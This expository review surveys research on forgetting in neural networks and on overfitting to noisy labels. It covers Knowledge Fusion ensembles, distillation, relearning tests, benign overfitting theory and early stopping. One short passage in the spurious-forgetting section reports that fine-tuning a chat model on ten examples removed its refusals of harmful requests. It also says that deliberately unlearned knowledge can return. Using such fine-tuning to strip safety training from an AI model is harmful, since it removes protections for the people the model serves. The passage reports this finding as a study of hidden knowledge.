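### Knowledge Fusion

Stern and Weinshall's method, Knowledge Fusion, leaves training unchanged and only needs saved checkpoints and a validation set. The method has four steps:

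1. Calculate the forget fraction of every epoch on the validation set and pick the epoch $A$ where it is highest.
2. For each image, average the class probabilities from the checkpoints at epochs $A-1$, $A$ and $A+1$. This makes the result less dependent on the exact choice of epoch.
3. Mix this average $p_A$ with the final network's probabilities $p_E$ to get $\varepsilon p_A + (1-\varepsilon)p_E$. Try every $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keep the one with the best validation accuracy.
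4. Treat the mixture as the new final network. Among the remaining epochs, find the one that gets the most of the mixture's mistakes right, and repeat until accuracy stops improving.

For example, suppose the final network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.40 for "cat", while the three checkpoints average 0.85. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the mixture gives "cat" 0.535, so it again predicts the correct class. If the final network gives a photograph of a dog 0.95 for "dog" and the checkpoints average only 0.30, the mixture gives "dog" 0.755, so it still predicts the correct class. The method works when the correct prediction, whether from the final network or the checkpoints, also tends to be the more confident one.

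The table gives test accuracy in percent for the final network, Knowledge Fusion and two simpler ensembles. One ensemble averages predictions from the last epochs of training, and the other from checkpoints spaced evenly through training. Both use as many checkpoints as Knowledge Fusion. Symmetric noise changes a label to any other class at random, and asymmetric noise follows a fixed rule, such as always changing "cat" to "dog".

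| Network and data | Final network | Last epochs | Evenly spaced | Knowledge Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric noise | 56.9 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric noise | 49.4 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| ResNet18, TinyImageNet, no added noise | 64.95 | 65.11 | 68.24 | 68.5 |
| ConvNeXt-large, ImageNet, no added noise | 82.92 | 83.02 | 83.86 | 83.96 |

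With 40% symmetric noise, Knowledge Fusion gained 10.1 percentage points, while evenly spaced checkpoints gained 9.6 without using the forget fraction. Even checkpoints from the last epochs gained 8.3. Jumps in the learning rate during these runs probably made the network forget some of the wrong labels it had fitted, so even late checkpoints may have differed a lot from the final one. Choosing epochs by how much the network later forgot helped more with asymmetric noise, where it added 2.2 points over even spacing.

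### How much of the gain is recovered knowledge

In the main experiments, Stern and Weinshall used half of the test set to choose the epochs and their weights, then measured accuracy on the other half. They averaged the results over three random splits. This keeps the tuning images separate from the scored ones, but on CIFAR-100 it also gives the method 5,000 extra images with correct labels, which are especially valuable when 40% of the training labels are wrong.

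As a control, they trained networks on 90% of the training set and used the remaining 10% for tuning, then retrained on the whole set with the same epochs and weights. The results were almost identical to the main ones for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet without added noise. This doesn't resolve the question for noisy data, where held-out images would have wrong labels too.

Early stopping also uses a validation set, so it is a fairer baseline than the final network. In a separate comparison with 40% symmetric noise, it reached 61.2% and Knowledge Fusion reached 65.8%. Someone who only wanted to avoid the damage from wrong labels could therefore have got part of the gain from a single earlier checkpoint.

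Any ensemble tends to help somewhat, because networks that make different mistakes can correct each other. In *Forget Me Not*, Stern and colleagues compared Knowledge Fusion with ensembles of networks trained separately from different starting weights. Their single networks were early-stopped:

| Data (ResNet18) | Single network | Separately trained ensemble | Knowledge Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
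| CIFAR-100, no added noise | 78.9 | 82.1 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric noise | 50.0 | 55.2 | 63.4 |
| TinyImageNet, no added noise | 65.3 | 71.9 | 68.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 40% symmetric noise | 49.8 | 57.6 | 55.7 |

Without added noise, combining separately trained networks gave a larger gain than Knowledge Fusion, and it doesn't rely on recovering anything a network had forgotten. The gains from Knowledge Fusion on clean data are therefore weak evidence of recovery. The result for asymmetric noise is much stronger evidence. If all the networks learn to label many cats as dogs, averaging them doesn't correct the mistake. Checkpoints from one network can correct it if they come from epochs when the network had fitted fewer of the wrong labels.

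Results from ConvNeXt networks of different sizes, trained on ImageNet, give some evidence that forgotten knowledge can be recovered on clean data. The large network had forgotten the most, and Knowledge Fusion improved its accuracy the most, by 1.04 points. The base network gained 0.26 points, and the small one barely changed. We would expect this pattern if the gains came from forgotten answers, though the comparison includes only three networks.

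An ensemble can also gain from old checkpoints when the main features never change. Stern and Weinshall froze the earlier layers of a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet and trained only a new two-layer classifier on top. Knowledge Fusion raised accuracy from 61.7% to 65.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 54.8% to 59.5% on TinyImageNet. The frozen layers were the same at every checkpoint, so none of this gain came from recovering features those layers had lost.

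### Passing the knowledge to a new network

Knowledge Fusion has to run an ensemble of several copies of the network on every new image. To avoid this, Stern and colleagues trained a new network of the original size to imitate the ensemble's predictions, a technique called knowledge distillation.

The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all the classes, after a step that makes them less extreme. If $z_c$ is a network's score for class $c$, the softened probability is

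$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ controls the amount of softening. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T = 1$, but 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12 at $T = 2.5$. The softened values tell the student more about which wrong classes the teacher considers plausible. The student minimises

$$\alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{label}}.$$

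KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $L_{\text{label}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on the labels. Stern and colleagues used $T = 2.5$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, so most of the training signal came from the teacher.

They also tried averaging the weights of the chosen checkpoints instead of their predictions, which is a simpler way to get a single network. CIFAR-100N in the table is a version of CIFAR-100 in which human annotators mislabeled about 40% of the images.

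| Data (ResNet18) | Early-stopped network | Knowledge Fusion | Averaged weights | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric noise | 59.0 | 67.4 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| CIFAR-100N | 54.5 | 63.0 | 62.7 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-100, no added noise | 78.9 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 80.3 |
| TinyImageNet, no added noise | 65.3 | 68.3 | 65.2 | 70.0 |

A new network can therefore acquire the ensemble's knowledge. It also outperformed the ensemble in all four cases, so distillation must do more than pass on recovered answers. Stern and colleagues cite earlier findings that a network can improve by learning from its own predictions, particularly when labels are noisy. Training a student only on the early-stopped network's predictions would show how much of the gain comes from distillation itself.

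With 40% asymmetric label noise, a student distilled from the separately trained ensemble reached 56.8% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for a student distilled from Knowledge Fusion. Distillation alone can't explain that difference, so the old checkpoints must have contributed something useful. With 40% symmetric noise on TinyImageNet, however, the student of the separately trained ensemble was slightly better, at 57.2% against 56.3%.

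The students were the same size as the original networks, so the original networks probably had room for the forgotten answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the labels had little influence on the students, which made them less likely to memorise the wrong ones.

Neither distillation nor weight averaging shows that the original network's final weights still held the knowledge. The distilled network learned it from old checkpoints, and weight averaging mixes old weights back in.

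### When a linear network forgets

In Stern and colleagues' analysis of deep linear networks, it is possible to calculate when forgetting happens. The network has $L$ layers and an overall weight $w_j$ along each data direction $j$. After $n$ steps of gradient descent,

$$w_j(n) \approx a_j^n\,w_j(0) + (1-a_j^n)\,w_j^{\text{opt}}, \qquad a_j = 1-\eta L s_j.$$

Here $w_j(0)$ is the starting weight, $w_j^{\text{opt}}$ is the weight that best fits the training data, and $s_j$ measures how strongly the training images vary along direction $j$. The weight gradually approaches its best value, as in linear regression, but starts from a random value.

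For an image with features $x_j$ and a correct label $y$ of 1 or $-1$, the network is right when $F(n) = y\sum_j w_j(n)x_j$ is positive. They call an image forgotten if the network gets it right before training and wrong at the end. Its forget time is the first step at which $F(n)$ is no longer positive. With a very small learning rate, $F$ changes at a rate of about

$$\frac{dF}{dn} \approx -\eta L\sum_j \big(w_j(0)-w_j^{\text{opt}}\big)\,s_j\,y\,x_j.$$

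The factor $s_j$ means that strong directions change an image's score sooner. Suppose two images each lie along a single direction, one strong and one weak, and training moves the score of each from 0.5 to −0.5. With the learning speeds from the early-stopping example, the network forgets the strong-direction image after 14 steps and the weak-direction image after 616.

The definition doesn't fit forgetting in image networks well. With two classes and random starting weights, a network gets about half of all images right by luck, so an image it later gets wrong may have been a lucky guess rather than something it learned. An image can also start out wrong, become right when the network fits a strong direction, and become wrong again when it fits a weak one. Its forget time then depends mostly on how long the network takes to fit the weak direction, even if the image lies mostly along the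 strong one.

The model shows that knowledge can be lost completely. The network approaches the same overall weights wherever it starts, so its final answers depend only on the training data. A saved checkpoint could still give the old correct answers, but no one could work them out from the final function. Deep networks that compute nonlinear functions may retain more of what they learned earlier.

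### Relearning as a test of the final weights

Stern and Weinshall tested running the final network on several altered copies of each test image and averaging its predictions. With 40% symmetric noise, this gave 63.6% accuracy, compared with 56.9% for the final network in the main runs. The final weights can therefore produce more correct answers than the network normally gives. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the additional answers the network had gotten right earlier in training and then forgotten.

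A relearning test is a more direct way to look for this kind of hidden knowledge. Someone who seems to have forgotten a list of words often learns it faster the second time, and psychologists call the time saved "savings". If a list took 20 repetitions to learn and 12 to relearn, the savings are 40%. For a neural network, relearning speed should be compared with how fast the network learns new examples of equal difficulty, starting from the same weights. Without this comparison, fast relearning may just mean that the network has become better at learning that kind of example.

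An even stronger test is to retrain the network on some forgotten items and check whether others come back. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a network with 100 hidden units on 100 pairs of random ten-bit strings, so that it produced the second string of each pair when given the first. They then trained it on five new pairs without repeating the old ones, which damaged its memory of the original 100. When they retrained it on only ten of the old pairs, its performance on the other 90 at first improved nearly as much as its performance on those ten.

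All the pairs were random, so the network could not have worked out the other 90 from the ten. Its weights must therefore still have contained information about those 90. Each connection in this network had a slow weight for lasting knowledge and a fast weight that shrank by 1% after every update. Retraining mainly changed the fast weights, which temporarily cancelled the damage to the slow ones. The five new pairs returned once the fast weights had faded.

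Hinton and Plaut explain the effect with a network that has only two weights and one output. On a graph of the two weights, the settings that satisfy each training pair form a straight line, and the point where two lines cross satisfies both pairs. New learning moves the weights away from this point. Retraining on one pair moves them straight towards its line, which usually brings them closer to the other line too.

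For example, suppose the inputs of the two pairs are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.87)$, which are 60° apart. If both weights are too high by 1, the errors on the two pairs are 1 and 1.37. Retraining on the first pair until its error is 0.8 also lowers the second error to 1.27. If the first weight is too high by 1 but the second is too low by 1, the same retraining raises the second error from 0.37 to 0.47. When new learning moves the weights in a random direction, retraining on one pair reduces the error on the other pair in two thirds of cases at this angle.

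The angle between two random lists of zeros and ones averages about 60°. At 90°, correcting one pair doesn't change the error on the other. The chance that correcting one pair reduces the error on the other doesn't depend on how far the weights have moved, so even badly damaged memories can begin to recover.

*Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) turns this into a general test. A network learns two sets of associations, partly forgets both, and then relearns only the second. The amount of "free-lunch learning" is the drop in error on the first set, from $E_{\text{pre}}$ to $E_{\text{post}}$. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which training on unrelated associations, with none of the old ones included, also restored forgotten associations.

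### Lost features or lost access

A network that learns one task and then another often does much worse on the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) asked how much of this damage is in the features. They point out that if training only changed the order of the features, the old final layer would become useless, though no information would be lost. They therefore fitted linear probes to the old task before and after the network learned the new one.

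In one experiment, a ResNet learned half of the CIFAR-10 classes and then the other half. Its accuracy on the first half fell from about 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of a probe on those classes fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. The early layers kept almost all their useful information, and most of the loss was in the last block of layers.

A ResNet18 was also trained on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks of ten classes each. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8% after it learned the other nine. A probe on its final features reached 64.8% on the first task, recovering 44 of the 61 lost percentage points. A network four times as wide kept more useful features, and the probe reached 70.5%, but the network's own accuracy was still only 21.2%.

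The probes were trained on all the old task's training data, so their success doesn't prove that the network remembered that task. The network may have learned features from later tasks that are also useful for the old one. With a different training loss, the probes' accuracy on the first task rose as the network learned more tasks. A fairer comparison would fit the same kind of probe to a network that had learned only the nine later tasks.

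### Spurious forgetting in language models

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using arbitrary facts. They trained a language model on 100,000 invented people with random birthdays, universities, employers and other details. They then taught the model to answer questions about these people, and afterwards about 20,000 new ones.

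Accuracy on the old people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of training on the new people. To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of it on half of the old people for one epoch and tested them on the other half. The copies answered nearly all the questions correctly if retraining began within the first 150 steps, and still answered 96% correctly if it began at the end of training on the new people.

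As in Hinton and Plaut's experiment, one person's birthday could not be inferred from data about the people used for retraining, so the model must have kept almost all the facts in its weights. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and suggest that the model had lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. The first 150 steps changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the earlier question-answering training, which suggests that those steps mainly undid that training. Keeping the lowest layers fixed raised final accuracy on the old people from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried that used no old data reached at most 22%.

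Another example comes from safety training. Training a chat model on ten examples made it stop refusing harmful requests, and training it on ten refusals then brought its refusal rate back from zero to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because refusals all follow the same pattern and the model could have learned it again from ten examples.

Models can also regain knowledge that developers have deliberately trained them to forget.

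Palit and colleagues found that a model can recover forgotten facts without retraining on them. Their model first learned two sets of invented people, A and B, whose details came from separate lists. They then trained it only on new people whose details came from B's list. The model's recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the same new people, and later declined slowly. Because this training never included A, the recovery must have come from information that survived in the model's weights.

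They explain this with a small network in which each fact has an input vector, or key,

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

The part $\mu$ is the same for all facts, $e_i$ is specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. Training on new facts changes the hidden-layer representation $h_a$ of an old fact at a rate of about

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

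where $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the new facts' loss with respect to their own representations. All the old representations therefore move together. If the new answers all come from B's list, the shared movement makes every answer on that list more likely and hides the facts about A. If they come from both lists, the pushes mostly cancel, and only slow forgetting remains.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales each representation to a fixed length. Suppose the part of a representation that identifies one fact has length 1, and the shared movement adds a part of length 3 at right angles to it. After rescaling, the identifying part is only 32% of the total length. Shrinking it helps at first, because the network's individual guesses about the new people are wrong. Once the network has learned the new facts, the shared part interferes with those as well, so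 training shrinks the shared part and the network can recall the old facts again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact build up and cause the later, lasting decline.

Palit and colleagues tested this explanation in the larger model by subtracting the average change in its output scores for the old facts. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

OLMo 2 1B, a language model already trained on ordinary text, was also trained on new facts. Its recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were random details about invented people, but it never recovered when they were about real products and their manufacturers. A product's type gives some clue to who makes it, so the shared movement stayed useful and training did not reverse it.

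Removing the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. This edit requires the original weights, so it doesn't test whether the facts can be recovered from the final weights alone. But it did more than undo the new training. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version remembered more old facts than the unedited model did when it knew the same number of new ones.

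### Answers forgotten during ordinary overfitting

No published study seems to have run a relearning test on held-out images that a network forgot during ordinary overfitting. Continual learning is only partly comparable, because the old task's data is removed when the new task begins, whereas an overfitting network keeps training on the same images, including the correctly labelled ones.

A test could begin with images that a network got right at its first minimum in test error and wrong at the end of training. Researchers would briefly train the final network on half of these, using the correct labels, and see how many of the others it then classified correctly. A gain might not reflect recovered knowledge, because training on some photographs of cats can teach a network to recognise others. Forgotten images may also be easier to learn than images that the network never got right. Researchers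 could address both problems by comparing networks that forgot a particular image with networks from other runs that never learned it.

A simpler test would be to fit a probe to the network's final features and score it only on the forgotten images. Chou and colleagues' probes kept the same overall accuracy while their network overfitted, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether the features still supported the right answers for the forgotten images.

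Palit and colleagues' model gives reason to expect some lasting damage. Symmetric label noise spreads the wrong labels over all the classes, much like new facts whose answers come from both lists. The wrong labels would therefore cause little shared movement, and most of the harm would come from separate changes to individual answers, which training does not reverse. The correctly labelled images might limit this harm, since the network keeps training on them.

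## Whether training to the end can beat early stopping on noisy data

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's larger, deeper networks did best after fitting all the random labels, so the usual argument for early stopping does not hold for them. Theorists already knew that a model can fit noisy labels with little loss of accuracy on new data, but that is a weaker result, because stopping early might still have been better.

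### Benign overfitting in linear regression

With more features than examples, minimum-norm least squares fits every training label, noise included. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this does little harm. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along each direction, $n$ the number of examples and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise. The first $k$ directions are the strong ones. The rest are so numerous and so weak that their variances add up to much more than $n\lambda_{k+1}$. If $k$ is well below $n$, the error from label noise is then, up to constant factors,

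$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}\right), \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

$R_k$ equals the number of weak directions if they all have the same variance, and is smaller if they don't. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions with variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones with variance 0.0001. The two terms are then 0.01 each, so fitting all the noise adds only about 2% of $\sigma^2$ to the error.

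The weak directions make this possible because each example has a different part lying in them. That part has a squared length of about 10, while the inner product of two examples' parts is typically about 0.03. The regression can therefore use an example's part to fit the noise in that example's label while hardly changing its predictions for other inputs, including new ones.

This works only if the strong directions contain most of the predictive signal. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally strong features and 100 training examples, the variance from label noise was also small, but the model missed 90% of the signal. Here, the model learns about 99% of each weight along the strong directions.

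The conditions are fairly delicate. If the inputs have infinitely many directions with fixed variances, those variances must shrink at almost exactly the right rate. For example, a $k$th variance proportional to $1/(k\log^2(k+1))$ works, but $1/k^2$ does not. With a large but finite number of directions, many more patterns of variances work, as long as there are far more directions than examples. The result also depends on choosing the shortest weight vector. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that for other choices, such as the smallest sum of absolute weights, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data are Gaussian.

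Bartlett and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't apply directly to deep networks, even to very wide ones that behave almost like linear models.

Even when overfitting is benign, fitting everything may not be the best choice. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, point out that a penalty on large weights can still lower the test error. Early stopping can do the same. In the example above, gradient descent fits the strong directions about 100 times as fast as the weak ones. Stopping after it has fit the strong directions but before it fits the weak ones would avoid most of the second term and roughly halve the error from label noise.

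### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compared stopping early with training to the end in networks that had to learn a rule and fit noise at the same time. They took 7,000 images from CIFAR-10: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 cars, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Nothing in a picture of a car predicts its label, so a network can fit these labels only by memorising them. The researchers measured test error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs, and tracked the share of training cars where the network's answer differed from the random label.

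They trained networks with about 1, 10 and 100 weights per training image. One had fixed random features and a trainable final layer. The others, with all layers trainable, ranged from a two-layer convolutional network to a residual network with a nominal depth of 28. These ran for 1,500 epochs with a constant learning rate, no altered copies of the images and no penalty on large weights. Each curve averages about 30 runs.

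In the networks with fixed features and the smaller or shallower ones, test error fell and then rose as they fitted the cars, as usually expected. The larger, deeper networks showed essentially no such rise. Their test error was lowest after they had fitted every random label, and stopping earlier gave no visible benefit.

Cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network could memorise them without affecting its answers on the test images. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with the random labels on 1,400 extra images of cats and dogs instead. With about 10 or 100 weights per image, the deeper networks again reached their lowest average test error after fitting all the random labels. Their error rose less afterwards than the two shallow models' did, though some still finished visibly above their lowest error.

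They also tried a more standard training method, with cross-entropy loss, randomly cropped and flipped images, and a falling learning rate. Five networks with about 2.7 million weights each fitted all the random labels, and their test error stayed close to its lowest level for the rest of training, up to 2,000 epochs in some cases. This is weaker evidence than the runs with a constant learning rate, because the learning rate had dropped to 1% of its peak by epoch 400, and a network that hardly changes can't get much worse.

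In every setting with random labels, the ResNet fitted them all without a substantial late rise in test error, even when the optimiser, batch size, number of images or share of random labels changed. Larger training sets and fewer random labels gave a lower final error.

From these results, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová propose that large, deep image networks with competitive test performance do not benefit from early stopping, even with extensive label noise. That is a broad claim for experiments with only two classes. With two classes, a random label is right half the time, so only about 10% of the training labels were wrong in the version with extra cats and dogs. They tried up to 80% random labels, but only on cars.

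Results with more classes don't fit the proposal well. Early stopping improved the accuracy of Stern and Weinshall's networks on noisy CIFAR-100 labels, and Heckel and Yilmaz found it important when training on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Those networks also differed in size and training method, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from the number of classes.

Where early stopping helps, the choice of stopping point also matters. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested a rule for small fully connected networks on MNIST. The rule stops training when the network's predictions are, on average, furthest from both even guessing and complete certainty. With up to 40% wrong labels, it did about as well as established rules, but at 60% or more it lost much more accuracy.

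### A kernel with a part for the rule and a part for the noise

To find out whether training to the end can really be the best choice, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed a simpler model that they could solve. A kernel is a fixed formula for how similar two inputs are. A kernel method predicts by adding up the similarities between a new input $x$ and the training inputs $x_i$, each multiplied by a weight:

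$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,k(x_i, x).$$

Training changes only the weights $a_i$. The sign of $f(x)$ gives the predicted class.

In Farné and colleagues' model, the inputs are random points in $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is large and the number of examples is a fixed multiple of $d$. A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels follow a linear rule, which assigns $1$ to one half of the space and $-1$ to the other. The rest, a fraction $\varepsilon$, are random, with $1$ and $-1$ equally likely.

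The kernel has the form $k(x,x') = g(x\cdot x'/d)$ for some smooth function $g$. Two different random inputs are almost at right angles in so many dimensions, so $x\cdot x'/d$ is close to 0. For an input compared with itself, it is 1. Only the behaviour of $g$ near 0 and its value at 1 therefore matter, and the table of similarities between all the training inputs is effectively

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \mu_1^2\,\frac{XX^\top}{d} + \mu_\star^2 I,$$

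with $\mu_1^2 = g'(0)$ and $\mu_\star^2 = g(1)-g(0)-g'(0)$. The rows of $X$ are the training inputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

The first part is an ordinary linear similarity, which lets the model apply what it learns from one example to others and so learn the rule. In the second part, each training example is similar only to itself, so the model can use this part to fit random labels without directly changing its predictions on new inputs, much as linear regression can use its weak directions. A purely linear model lacks this second part, so it has to distort its rule to fit random labels.

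The second part also affects the rule indirectly, because it fits some of each label that the linear part would otherwise have to fit. At the end of training, the model has learned only a share

$$\frac{s}{s+b}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2},$$

of the best-fitting weight along a direction of strength $s$. A penalty on large weights in linear regression shrinks the weights in exactly this way, so the kernel has a penalty built in, and its size $b$ depends only on the ratio of the two parts.

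### Three kinds of kernel

The best size for the penalty depends on how noisy the labels are. One part of each label is proportional to the linear rule's score, and the rest acts as noise. The best value of $b$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the proportional part, much like the best penalty in the earlier regression example. Here it is

$$b_c = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1.$$

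With 10% random labels, $b_c$ is 0.94, which corresponds to a critical ratio $\mu_1/\mu_\star$ of 1.03. The critical ratio is 0.83 with 20% random labels and 0.44 with 50%.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that early stopping helps if the kernel's ratio is above a critical value, and that otherwise test error keeps falling until the model has fitted every label exactly. The critical value doesn't depend on the number of examples per dimension or on the size of the random starting weights.

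Their formulas give the following test errors for three kernels, with 10% random labels, 1.5 examples per dimension and random starting weights:

| Training time | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong linear part (ratio 3) | 50% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 25.4% | 26.5% | 26.7% |
| Critical kernel (ratio 1.03) | 50% | 38.5% | 25.7% | 24.6% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| Weak linear part (ratio 1/3) | 50% | 27.6% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

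The kernel with the strong linear part has too small a penalty ($b = 0.11$). Its error reaches a minimum of about 25.3% shortly before time 3, then rises as the linear part fits noise along its weaker directions. By time 3, the model already matches about 98% of the random labels, so the later increase in error comes mostly from pushing its outputs closer to exactly 1 or −1.

The kernel with the weak linear part has too large a penalty, at $b = 9$. It never overfits, so stopping it early would not help, but it makes too little use of the weaker directions and ends at 26.1%. A curve that never turns up therefore does not show that a model is doing as well as it could.

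The critical kernel's error falls to 24.6% and stays there while the model fits every label exactly. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that no other kernel in this family does as well at any stopping time, so training to the end can beat early stopping even when many labels are pure noise. The right explicit penalty would also bring the first kernel's error down to 24.6%, but the model would no longer fit its training labels exactly. Early stopping does slightly worse than that penalty because it shrinks the directions in different proportions.

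The critical kernel is the best in its family, but other methods can do better. In one case with 10% random labels and about 2.2 examples per dimension, Farné and colleagues calculate that the lowest error for kernels trained with squared error is 20.8%, while the best possible method reaches 20.1%.

A kernel is also unlikely to be critical without tuning. A very wide network with fixed random features behaves like a kernel method, and its ratio depends on the function that each unit applies to its input. The values that Farné and colleagues list give a ratio of about 1.66 for the common ReLU function, which sets negative inputs to zero, and 3.25 for a smooth S-shaped function. The critical ratio never exceeds 1.32, however few of the labels are random, so early stopping improves networks with either function. Someone could choose a kernel to match the noise, but would need to know how many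 labels are random.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also tried kernels of different widths on 3,072 images of cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars. Some kernels got clearly worse late in training, while others hardly did. As in the model, kernels that gained little from early stopping weren't necessarily the most accurate.

### What the kernel model leaves out

With the critical kernel, test error falls until all the random labels are fitted, much as it does with the large, deep networks, but the causes may differ. The kernel stays fixed during training, while a deep network changes its features. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová don't explain how training would bring those features close to the critical balance, or measure whether it does. One could check this by calculating a kernel from a trained network's features and measuring how much of it carries over to new images and how much only separates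 individual training images.

The theory covers the case of two classes, squared error, and a linear rule that has no special relation to the directions in which the inputs vary most. In real images, those directions often carry much of the useful information. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová note that the boundary could move in such cases.

The proofs described earlier for shallow networks that do learn features reach the opposite conclusion, that early stopping is better. Depth may explain the difference, since the two-layer network in the image experiments also got worse late in training. But no theory yet shows why depth would help.

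### Too much feature learning

Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) found in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* that larger changes in a deep network's features are better only up to a point. They multiplied the network's output by a constant $c$ and divided the learning rate by $c$. With a small $c$, the weights must change more before the outputs fit the labels, so the features also change more. With a large $c$, the features stay close to their random starting values, and the network behaves like a kernel method. They call $1/c$ the feature-learning strength.

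The experiments used VGG and ResNet networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 80 epochs without added label noise, and compared only settings in which the networks reached at least 99% training accuracy. An intermediate strength of feature learning gave the best test accuracy in every network. In one case on CIFAR-100, strengthening feature learning by lowering $c$ from its usual value of 1 to 1/16 raised the best test accuracy from 53.57% to 59.76%, but lowering it further reduced accuracy.

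These figures are the highest test accuracy reached in each run, so the decline at very small $c$ isn't caused by training for too long. Yeom and colleagues also stopped each network at its lowest validation loss, and the best value of $c$ stayed the same.

Yeom and colleagues explain the decline with a two-layer network that separates two overlapping clouds of points. When feature learning is very strong, the hidden units first line up with the average of the training examples in each class. In a small training set, this average differs from the true centre of the class. For example, if the dogs in the training photographs were on grass more often than most dogs are, the average would include some of that grass. The units then stay close to this slightly wrong direction, which the researchers call over-alignment. With weaker feature learning, the units can end up further from the average.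 They can then learn the true direction, but also directions that fit accidents of individual examples.

Their upper bound on test error has one term for each of these problems, and the best strength balances the two. With enough data, the average points in the right direction and over-alignment disappears. The proof needs strict conditions on the training set. One is that examples of the same class all point in broadly similar directions, and examples of different classes in broadly opposite ones.

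Neither the experiments nor the proof includes wrong labels. Random label errors would make the class averages less reliable, which might favour weaker feature learning. But in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiments, networks with nearly fixed features got worse late in training. Nobody seems to have varied feature-learning strength and label noise together to see which effect is larger.

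## Whether the findings hold for diffusion and language models

Almost all the deep networks in the previous sections were image classifiers, whose inputs each have one correct answer. Generative models produce new images or text, so many outputs can be good, and a model that perfectly copies its training data has failed. Double descent also occurs in image generators, but the second descent leads them towards copying. When language models train repeatedly on the same text, their validation loss usually rises without falling again, although some abilities can improve while it rises.

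### Malign overfitting in diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

In training, the program takes an image $x$ and mixes it with noise $\xi$:

$$y = e^{-t}x + \sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}\,\xi.$$

A larger $t$ means more noise. The network receives $y$ and predicts $\xi$, and the loss is the average squared error. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) found in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* that very large networks don't overfit benignly, although one might expect them to because this is a regression problem.

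Urfin and colleagues trained U-Nets, a common design for this task, for two million steps. The networks had between 29,000 and 240 million weights, and the training sets contained 512 to 8,192 greyscale face photographs from the CelebA collection, each 32 by 32 pixels. Normally, the program draws fresh noise every time it uses an image. Urfin and colleagues instead gave each image $m$ fixed noise draws, so that a large enough network could fit every training target exactly.

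As the networks got larger, test loss fell, rose to a peak near the interpolation threshold and fell again. But it levelled off above its first minimum.

To find out what sets the position of the peak, they also solved a simpler model with $p$ fixed random features and a trainable final layer. With $n$ training images and $m$ noise draws per image, its test loss starts to rise near $p = n$, whatever the value of $m$, and peaks near $p = nm$. For 2,000 images with 8 draws each, the loss would start to rise at about 2,000 features and peak at about 16,000.

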